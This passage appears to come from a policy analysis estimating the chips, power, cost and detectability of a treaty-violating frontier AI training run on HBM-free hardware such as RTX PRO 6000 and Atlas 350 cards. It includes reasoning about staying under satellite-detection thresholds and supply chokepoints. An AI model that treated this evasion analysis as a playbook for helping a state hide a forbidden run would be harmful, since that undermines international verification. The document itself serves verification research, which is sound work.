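The low case assumes 30 percent utilisation and no extra waiting during rollouts. The high case assumes 15 percent utilisation, with memory limiting the reference run for 60 percent of its time. The Atlas 350's utilisation range already allows for different amounts of waiting, so it gets no separate rollout step, and the RTX 5090 doesn't need one. Cells with three figures show the low, central and high cases, in that order.

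| System and length of run | Chips (thousands) | Facility power (MW) | Energy (GWh) | Cost at rental prices ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 100 days | 146 | 270 | 650 | 1.9 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 100 days | 500 / 900 / 3,000 | 630 / 1,140 / 4,000 | 1,500 / 2,700 / 9,500 | 3.2 / 5.8 / 20 |
| H200, one year | 36 | 67 | 590 | 1.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000, one year | 101 / 150 / 262 | 127 / 189 / 331 | 1,100 / 1,700 / 2,900 | 2.4 / 3.5 / 6.2 |
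| Atlas 350, one year | 165 / 254 / 547 | 209 / 321 / 692 | 1,800 / 2,800 / 6,100 | No rental price |
| RTX 5090, one year | 490 / 780 / 1,900 | 620 / 990 / 2,400 | 5,400 / 8,700 / 21,000 | 6.0 / 9.5 / 23 |

HBM-free chips are very poorly suited to a 100-day deadline. No number of RTX 5090s can meet it. Meeting it with Atlas 350s would take 1.1 million cards in the low case and 2.8 million in the central case.

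The RTX PRO 6000 compares much better with the H200 when the run can take a year instead of 100 days. Over a year, an RTX PRO 6000 cluster needs 4.1 times as many chips as an H200 cluster, uses 2.8 times the power and costs 2.1 times as much. Over 100 days, those ratios are 6.2, 4.2 and 3.1.

The energy figures are somewhat too high, because they assume that chips draw full power while they wait for a failed server to recover.

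The Atlas 350 has no public rental price, so this estimate uses its purchase price of about $12,400 a card. Rahman multiplies the price of a chip by 1.64 to cover its server and by another 1.23 to cover the cluster's network. This brings the cost of each Atlas 350 to about $25,000 and the cost of the one-year cluster to $6.4 billion in the central case, with low and high cases of $4.1 billion and $13.7 billion. H200s for a one-year run would cost about $1.7 billion to buy. However, Rahman's factors are based on expensive chips, and a cheap card still needs a full server, so the actual cost for the Atlas 350 may be higher.

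### Rougher figures for SRAM and stacked DRAM

A run on Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 would need 278,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation, slightly fewer than on the RTX PRO 6000. At the Atlas 350's utilisation range, it would need between 445,000 and 1.1 million, before any allowance for failures. These figures rely on the company's own speed claim. The chip has no published power draw or price, so they can't be converted into megawatts or dollars.

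The Cerebras estimate depends on a guess about the speed each wafer would sustain. At 10 quadrillion useful operations per second, or 8 percent of the advertised peak, the frontier run would take about 5,800 wafers. Half that speed would double the count. A cluster of ordinary SRAM dies is even harder to estimate, because its speed would depend almost entirely on links that nobody has built at that scale.

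### Trading chips for time

A state may have a fixed stock of chips and no firm deadline. The failure formula then turns round:

days = 100 × *w* × (1/chips + 1/1.01 million)

The first term shrinks as the state adds chips, but the second doesn't. However many cards the state uses, the run takes at least 47 days in the RTX PRO 6000's central case and at least 159 days for the RTX 5090.

| Chips in stock | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | Atlas 350 | RTX 5090 |
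|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146,000 | 100 days | 370 (260–590) | 580 (410–1,010) | 1,260 (940–1,890) |
| 300,000 | 55 days | 210 (140–330) | 320 (220–560) | 700 (520–1,040) |
| 600,000 | 34 days | 130 (90–200) | 200 (140–340) | 430 (320–640) |

With 146,000 chips each, the RTX PRO 6000 run takes 3.7 times as long as the H200 run. Failures take the same share of the time in both runs, so they don't affect this ratio. Finishing in the same time as the H200 run would take 6.2 times as many RTX PRO 6000 cards. Doubling the stock of these cards from 300,000 to 600,000 shortens the run by only 39 percent.

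These times are probably a little too long for the smaller stocks, because the utilisation ranges allow for the problems of a very large cluster, and a cluster of 146,000 should have fewer of them.

How long can a run usefully last before a later one overtakes it? Rahman applies a formula in which the longest sensible run is

longest run = 1 / (growth of hardware + growth of software + growth of spending)

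with each rate as a continuous annual rate. Chips now improve 1.37-fold a year for the same money, training methods threefold, and spending grows 3.5-fold, which gives about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed these to 6, 50 and 3 percent a year, the limit would be 740 days.

So an effective treaty would also make slow hardware more useful. In the central case, a 740-day run needs 69,000 RTX PRO 6000s drawing 87 megawatts, which is less than half as many chips as the 100-day reference and a third of its power. The 740-day figure depends on assumed growth rates, and Rahman calls it potentially generous to the violator.

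Some treaty drafts limit processing speed as well as total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list two, with ceilings of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. A ceiling on rated speed lengthens a run more on hardware that achieves a smaller share of its rated speed. At 10^20, H200s would finish the frontier run in about 140 days and RTX PRO 6000s in about 290. At 10^19, the H200s would take three and a half years and the RTX PRO 6000s nearly seven, both well past 740 days.

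### The run at the treaty threshold

At 10^24 FLOP and equal utilisation, the 100-day run needs 292 H200s or about 1,400 RTX 5090s, whose boards draw 0.8 megawatts. The ratio is 4.7, exactly as for the frontier run. After the corrections the penalty is smaller, because small clusters have higher utilisation and hardly ever fail. The same method, with the treaty utilisation ranges and 25 minutes lost per failure, gives these totals:

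| System, 100 days | Chips | Facility power (MW) | Energy (GWh) | Cost at rental prices ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 292 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 580 / 760 / 1,050 | 0.7 / 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.7 / 2.3 / 3.2 | 3.7 / 4.9 / 6.8 |
| Atlas 350 | 1,000 / 1,500 / 3,000 | 1.3 / 1.9 / 3.8 | 3.0 / 4.5 / 9.2 | No rental price |
| RTX 5090 | 1,400 / 1,900 / 2,800 | 1.8 / 2.4 / 3.6 | 4.2 / 5.7 / 8.6 | 4.7 / 6.2 / 9.4 |

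In the run at the treaty threshold, a chip penalty of 2.6 means 470 extra cards, or about 60 more servers. In the frontier run, the penalty of 6.2 means 750,000 extra cards and another 870 megawatts. Even the worst case at the threshold, 3,000 Atlas 350s, would cost about $76 million and draw less than 4 megawatts. The reference H200s would cost about $9 million, excluding the network, at the price Scher and colleagues give of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s.

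The results scale almost in proportion to the compute ceiling if it is somewhat higher. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the next-lowest strict threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten list, would need about 8,000 RTX PRO 6000s for 100 days.

A hundred RTX PRO 6000s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP in the central case. This kind of arithmetic can be checked against Rahman's figure for 32 H100s running in FP8, which reach 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 740 days on hardware worth $1.6 million. The formula used here gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same chips at 40 percent utilisation. The difference arises because Rahman subtracts about 20 percent for slow connections.

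### Which inputs matter most

The table varies one input at a time around the central case for the RTX PRO 6000 frontier run. In the central case, the cost ratio relative to H200s is 3.1 if both runs take 100 days and 2.1 if both take one year.

| Input | Range | Cost ratio, 100 days | Cost ratio, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost per failure | 3 to 10 minutes | 3.1 to impossible | 2.1 to 2.6 |
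| Utilisation of the RTX PRO 6000 | 30 to 15 percent | 1.9 to 8.4 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| Hourly price of the RTX PRO 6000 | $1.69 to $4.15 | 2.0 to 4.8 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Chip-hours per failure | 83,000 to 30,000 | 2.5 to 5.7 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Utilisation of the H200 | 30 to 40 percent | 2.3 to 3.1 | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| Share of reference time limited by memory | 20 to 60 percent | 2.8 to 3.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Electricity tariff | 8 to 25 cents per kWh | 3.1 to 3.2 | 2.1 |

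Restarts took Meta roughly ten minutes before it changed its software. A state with ordinary recovery software could not finish the 100-day run with these cards. In a one-year run, slow recovery adds about a quarter to the cost.

Electricity is the smallest part of the cost. This agrees with a study of training costs by Epoch AI, which found that energy made up only 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a model. The estimate assumes that the host computer draws 300 watts per card. Using the H200 server's 575 watts instead would increase the facility's power requirement by 28 percent but leave the rental-based cost unchanged.

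The memory input also ranks low because each extra card adds bandwidth. But the range may be too narrow for reinforcement learning. Rollouts are a form of inference, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software alone can change real performance by more than a factor of ten on the same hardware.

An error in the assumed speed causes a larger error in the number of cards, because larger clusters lose more time to failures. If the 100-day run needs 10 percent more working cards than the central case assumes, it needs 21 percent more in total. The same error adds 57 percent in the high case and 12 percent in a one-year run. Doubling the target to 10^27 FLOP, about the size estimated for OpenAI's Astra, roughly doubles the number of cards for a one-year run but raises the 100-day cluster from 900,000 cards to more than five million. The penalty ratio is therefore stable across targets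 only while failures take up a small share of the run.

Errors may also be correlated. A team that can't overlap its gradient exchange with computation will probably also be slow to recover from failures. If errors in all the one-year inputs in the table except recovery time pushed the cost ratio in the same direction, it could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 6. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and a ratio of roughly 1.1 to 4 is more likely.

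These estimates omit research staff, and including them would lower the overall penalty. In Epoch AI's study, staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs, and a state would pay most of that with either kind of chip. If staff made up 40 percent of the reference cost and their number stayed the same, a hardware cost ratio of 2.1 would become a total cost ratio of about 1.7. Adapting software to unusual hardware would take extra engineers, though, which would reduce this effect.

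### How much of the penalty comes from memory

The frontier chip ratios before failures are 3.7 for the RTX PRO 6000 and 5.8 for the Atlas 350. They divide roughly as follows among the four causes:

| Cause | RTX PRO 6000 | Atlas 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Manufacturing process and chip design | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product restrictions | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Software and cluster size | 1.3 | 1.6 |
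| Together | 3.7 | 5.8 |

For the RTX PRO 6000, the memory factor is the slowdown if memory bandwidth limits the reference run for 40 percent of its time. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from Nvidia's product choices. The card has half the H200's arithmetic speed, which contributes a factor of 2.0, and its slow PCIe link contributes another 1.3. The last factor of 1.3 accounts for the drop in utilisation from a treaty-sized cluster to a frontier one.

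The memory factor in the second column is the middle of the 1.3 to 1.6 range estimated for the 950PR against the 950DT. The 950DT has half the H200's peak speed, only partly because of its manufacturing process. Epoch AI's comparison of the 950 with Nvidia's newer B300 lists die area, transistor density, matrix unit design, clock speed and power limits as factors, and nobody outside the companies can separate their effects cleanly. The 1.3 for product restrictions is the gap between the chip Huawei announced and the card it sold, but that gap might reflect low yields instead. The remainder is attributed to software.

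If Huawei had unlimited HBM, the memory factor would disappear and the Atlas 350's ratio would fall from 5.8 to 4.0. Better memory would cut the RTX PRO 6000's ratio from 3.7 to 3.3. These gains are modest because both products have slow arithmetic. A designer with access to TSMC who put GDDR on a full-speed H200 would lose a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, and memory would account for almost all of that penalty.

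Failures then magnify the effect of whichever cause is present. In a 100-day run, removing the 1.15 factor for memory would shrink the RTX PRO 6000 cluster by about 23 percent, rather than the 13 percent that the factor alone implies.

### Comparison with published estimates

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the closest published figure. It estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Our range for the RTX 5090 in a run at the treaty threshold is clearly worse, at 4.7 to 9.4.

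Much of the gap probably comes from Nvidia's half-speed limit on gaming cards. The RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's speed without the limit but only a sixth with it. Baker and colleagues also get a ratio of three, counting 100 high-end gaming GPUs as equal to 33 H100s. They compare 8-bit integer operations, which the limit doesn't affect, so the ratio is correct for that comparison but too low for training.

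IAPS also finds consumer GPUs three to six times as cost-effective as data-centre GPUs in theoretical performance, because they cost less than a tenth as much. At Runpod's rents, the RTX 5090 is slightly less cost-effective than the H200, which may be because the rent includes the server. If an H100 costs $25,000, as Rahman assumes, an RTX 5090 would cost at most $2,500. The 1,900 RTX 5090s in the central treaty case would then cost at most $4.7 million as bare cards, compared with $7.3 million for the H100s they replace. The cost penalty could therefore disappear if the state could get servers cheaply.

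Actual rental prices for the previous generation support the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues, who built RoundPipe, paid $2.32 an hour for a server with eight RTX 4090s, while a server with eight A800s cost $8.16. The RTX 4090 server was cheaper per token for every model they tried. But the A800 is a much weaker reference than the H200.

A different reference can also raise the estimated cost penalty. Scher and colleagues price training on Nvidia's B200 in FP8 at 50 percent utilisation. At Runpod's price, 10^24 FLOP would then cost about $1 million, compared with $3.7 million for the H200 reference. The central RTX PRO 6000 estimate would be nearly five times the B200 cost, instead of 1.3 times the H200 cost. This comparison overstates the penalty somewhat, because the RTX PRO 6000 could also use FP8.

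Epoch AI rates Huawei's Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100, which matches the FP8 rows at the start of the estimate. That figure compares only specifications, while the central ratio of 5.8 for the Atlas 350 also accounts for the card's reduced speed and low utilisation.

The estimates for gaming cards may be too pessimistic. Luo and colleagues calculate that training Puro-2B would have taken about 30,300 card-hours in BF16. At the same rate, 10^24 FLOP would take about 750 RTX 5090s for 100 days, little more than half the 1,400 in the low case. However, Puro-2B was small enough to fit on two cards, and an H200 would also exceed 40 percent utilization on such a model, so the ratio between the two chips would change less than the number of cards.

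## Whether a determined state could and would pay

At the treaty threshold, the penalty is too small to stop any government. Even on Atlas 350s, the run costs about $38 million in the central case, including servers and network. The frontier run is a harder question because it takes billions of dollars, hundreds of megawatts and hundreds of thousands of chips, and a state that can easily find the money may still be unable to get the chips.

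### Money

In the central case, a one-year frontier run costs about $3.5 billion on RTX PRO 6000s at rental prices, or $6.4 billion on Atlas 350s at purchase prices. The same run on H200s costs about $1.7 billion at either rental or purchase prices, so the weaker chips add roughly $2 billion to $5 billion.

Governments have paid far more than this for things they thought vital. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or over $30 billion in today's money. Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, or well over $150 billion today. Governments also spend similar sums on less urgent things. According to Wang and colleagues, investors backed by the city of Hefei put 14.4 billion yuan (about $2.1 billion) into CXMT's first phase. That is more than the RTX PRO 6000s would add to the cost of a frontier run.

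The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair, because that project's cost includes laboratories, factories and staff, while the $6.4 billion covers only the final training run. If the whole programme, including experiments, failed attempts and researchers, cost five times as much as the final run, the total would be $32 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project.

Companies already spend more than this on AI chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The 254,000 Atlas 350s for a one-year run would cost about a quarter of that as bare cards. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, which would cost about $240 billion at Epoch's figure of roughly $40,000 for a B300.

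A state that had to buy 900,000 RTX PRO 6000s to finish the run in 100 days would pay well over the $5.8 billion estimated from rents. Renting one card for that long costs about $6,500, which is less than its purchase price. The United States or China could still afford to buy them, but few other governments could.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half are 950PRs, a figure that comes from Huawei's reported plan, and their memory probably isn't HBM. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, and Epoch AI expects three quarters of those to use Chinese HBM.

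On paper, 750,000 950PRs running at the announced FP8 speed and 40 percent utilisation would do 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, five times the frontier target. With corrections for the slower card on sale, the use of BF16, lower utilisation and failures, the whole year's output would need about 170 days (range 120 to 300) to finish the frontier run.

A state that could wait a year would need about a third of Huawei's planned output, while the run at the treaty threshold would need less than one day of that output.

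Memory supply wouldn't be the obstacle. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and that it will use 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026. They put the yield of its HBM3 at around 25 percent and say a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. If the Atlas 350 uses LPDDR, the memory in the cards for a one-year run would take a tiny share of CXMT's output.

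Finished cards are much scarcer. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that 750,000 950PRs were unlikely to meet demand from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Standard reports that the price of a card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by September. Supplies were so tight that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chip designer, gave ByteDance processors it had set aside for its own use. The Chinese government could probably claim a third of Huawei's 950PRs, but China's AI companies would have to do without them.

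Other countries are in a weaker position. A state without a chip industry would have to get about 250,000 cards from Huawei, or 150,000 RTX PRO 6000s from Nvidia's customers. For most governments, getting the cards would be harder than paying for them.

### What Chinese companies and governments already accept

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weak chips by using more of them and more electricity. Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, compares it with the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Huawei's system does 300 quadrillion BF16 operations per second and draws 559 kilowatts, while the Nvidia rack does about 180 quadrillion and draws 145 kilowatts. Shilov calls Huawei's system 166 percent faster, but he must mean 1.66 times as fast. Huawei's system therefore uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025),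 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the ratio at 2.6.

Shilov expects customers to care very little about power consumption if Huawei can deliver enough systems with good software. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* cites SemiAnalysis's explanation that efficiency matters less in China than in the West because China generates so much power.

This is good evidence that Chinese buyers will accept an inefficient system, but weak evidence that they would accept one without HBM. The CloudMatrix uses 910Cs, which have HBM. TechRadar reports that it has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of the Nvidia rack, or about a quarter more bandwidth for each operation. Its buyers pay extra for electricity because the chips are less advanced, not because they lack HBM.

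The CloudMatrix's power penalty is also smaller when it is compared with an H200 server instead of the newer GB200. It then uses only about 1.4 times as much power at rated speed. A one-year frontier run on Atlas 350s would use 4.7 times as much energy as the H200 run, once lower utilisation and failures are included, so the CloudMatrix isn't evidence that anyone would accept a penalty that large.

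Local governments in China have reportedly helped to pay for the electricity that inefficient chips use. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) reports that these governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres that used domestic chips. Il Sole 24 Ore names the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and says that technology companies had complained about the cost of using Chinese processors. According to Wccftech, these processors are 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20.

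Tom's Hardware reports a subsidised price of about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. It says the provinces also offered cash incentives large enough to pay for running a data centre for about a year. All four outlets rely on one Financial Times article with unnamed sources, and no provincial government seems to have published the terms.

If 0.4 yuan is half the normal price, the subsidy is also about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, subsidizing the one-year Atlas 350 run would cost about $160 million, compared with $6.4 billion for the hardware. The subsidies show that local governments will pay for wasted electricity, which is one of the smallest costs of a frontier run.

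Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies pay for HBM when they can get it. Huawei keeps HBM for its training chip and plans no return to slower memory. The Standard reports that Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards making HBM, even though ordinary DRAM currently earns the company more.

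The prices of Huawei's cards raise a doubt about the estimates. If Atlas 350s can do the same training for little more than half the chip cost, it is unclear why anyone would pay for the 950DT. Perhaps most buyers want the bandwidth for generating text, which is a large part of commercial demand. Alternatively, slow memory may hurt training more than the estimates allow, but the first explanation seems more likely.

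### The argument over HBM as a chokepoint

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* says that HBM is practical to control because manufacturers make it separately from the processor and join the two later, so a government can restrict the memory on its own. The article says that the American controls are having an effect but have significant gaps.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that HBM is hard to replace at scale. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent. Epoch AI also doubts that LPDDR and other alternatives would close the gap.

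The opposing argument is that a determined buyer can make do with worse chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says that the first American chip controls, in 2022, were based on an underestimate of how far developers could get by using many weaker processors. It calls this workaround effective, though perhaps radically inefficient. The same reasoning applies to slow memory.

Both arguments can be right, because an export control aims to keep a rival far behind, while a treaty aims to prevent even one forbidden run. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026, counting chips with any type of memory, as equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, so the United States keeps a huge lead. But at 40 percent utilisation, those chips could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is six times the frontier target and more than enough for one forbidden run.

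Better algorithms could widen this difference. Epoch AI says they might reduce the need for memory bandwidth and make other memory more useful, but would also help Nvidia. Nvidia's gains keep the gap from closing in a race, but they don't help under a treaty, because the violator only has to finish its own run.

China would also have little reason to avoid HBM unless inspectors were watching. A one-year frontier run would take about 120,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, which use HBM, by the same method as the other estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 in 2026. The Atlas 350 would be the better choice only if a treaty already controlled the HBM chips.

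The history of weapons programmes suggests that a state would pay the higher price if it thought its security depended on the result. A government willing to break a major treaty at a cost of $1.7 billion is unlikely to be deterred by a cost of $6.4 billion. The risk of getting caught would probably matter much more than the cost of the chips. The higher cost might still deter a government that expected only a small advantage from the model, or one that had to take the chips from its own companies.

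Monitoring HBM through three suppliers will also become harder. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent in 2028. Inspectors would also have to monitor CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker.

A more promising reply to the substitution argument is that every accelerator needs an advanced processor, whatever memory it has. Doing without HBM increases the number of processors needed, which are also scarce. Because the Atlas 350's memory is slower, a frontier run needs about 1.45 times as many. Epoch AI similarly argues that if Huawei's future chips paired more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, the shortage could move from memory to the processors that SMIC makes.

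SMIC's limited supply probably would not prevent a single run. Tom's Hardware reports that the company wants to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre chips fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. At yields of 20 to 35 percent, the processors for 254,000 Atlas 350s would take 10,000 to 18,000 wafers. That is two to four weeks of production at the starting rate, although SMIC's customers need the same lines for other chips.

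Few factories can make processors, so controlling them would leave inspectors few places to watch. But a treaty would have to choose the right factories. SMIC makes the processor for Huawei's 950PR without ASML's most advanced machines. If the memory is LPDDR from CXMT, the 950PR avoids all four bottlenecks on which Koopmanschap and Barten base their tracking scheme.

Their scheme could still cover it, because it would halt production at any factory that the parties can't track. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. So controlling processors could make up for the weakness of HBM controls, provided China let inspectors into SMIC. Nvidia's graphics cards would be easier to track at the source, since TSMC makes their processors, but the treaty would have to count them as AI chips.

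Export controls already affect some of the substitutes for HBM. The American rules of December 2024 restricted equipment for making HBM, and CSIS notes that they also restricted more of the equipment for making ordinary DRAM and for advanced packaging. These restrictions may slow CXMT's growth, but the company already makes far more LPDDR than one training run would need.

### Power and secrecy

Extra chips also use more power, which makes a data centre easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s draw. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Its size depends on how much heat the chips give off, so satellite detection works just as well on chips without HBM.

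The table gives the facility power for the central cases, in megawatts.

| Training run | H200 | RTX PRO 6000 | Atlas 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 5.4 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP in one year | 67 | 189 | 321 |

At the treaty threshold, the penalty makes almost no difference to detection. Even in the worst case, a training run on the Atlas 350 would draw less than 4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, so inspectors would have a very long list of candidates.

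The penalty matters most for detection at around 10^25 FLOP, the ceiling in one of the draft treaties. An H200 cluster would stay well below the 10-megawatt limit, while a cluster of RTX PRO 6000s would be right at it and one of Atlas 350s would draw twice as much. There are also far fewer data centres of that size to check. The same estimate puts the number above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, though it probably misses some in China.

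A frontier run would exceed the limit with any of these chips. The extra power that HBM-free chips draw could still help inspectors find a site the state tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. At about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, those facilities would draw roughly 10 to 100 megawatts. The H200 cluster falls within that range, but the HBM-free clusters exceed it even in their low cases, at 127 megawatts for the RTX PRO 6000 and 209 megawatts for the Atlas 350.

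The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it rests on one public analysis. Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, but the largest of those four drew only 3.2 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. If the limit were 5 megawatts, satellites might also find the H200 cluster for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and the penalty would matter less for that run.

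Satellite images also can't show what a data centre is computing. Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement to other kinds of verification, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes. They say the success of these programmes depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are.

Weaker chips probably increase that number for a large run. The one-year frontier run needs about 32,000 servers with Atlas 350s, compared with 4,500 with H200s, and people have to install and repair all of them. A run at the treaty threshold needs about 190 servers with Atlas 350s or 37 with H200s, and a small team could maintain either set.
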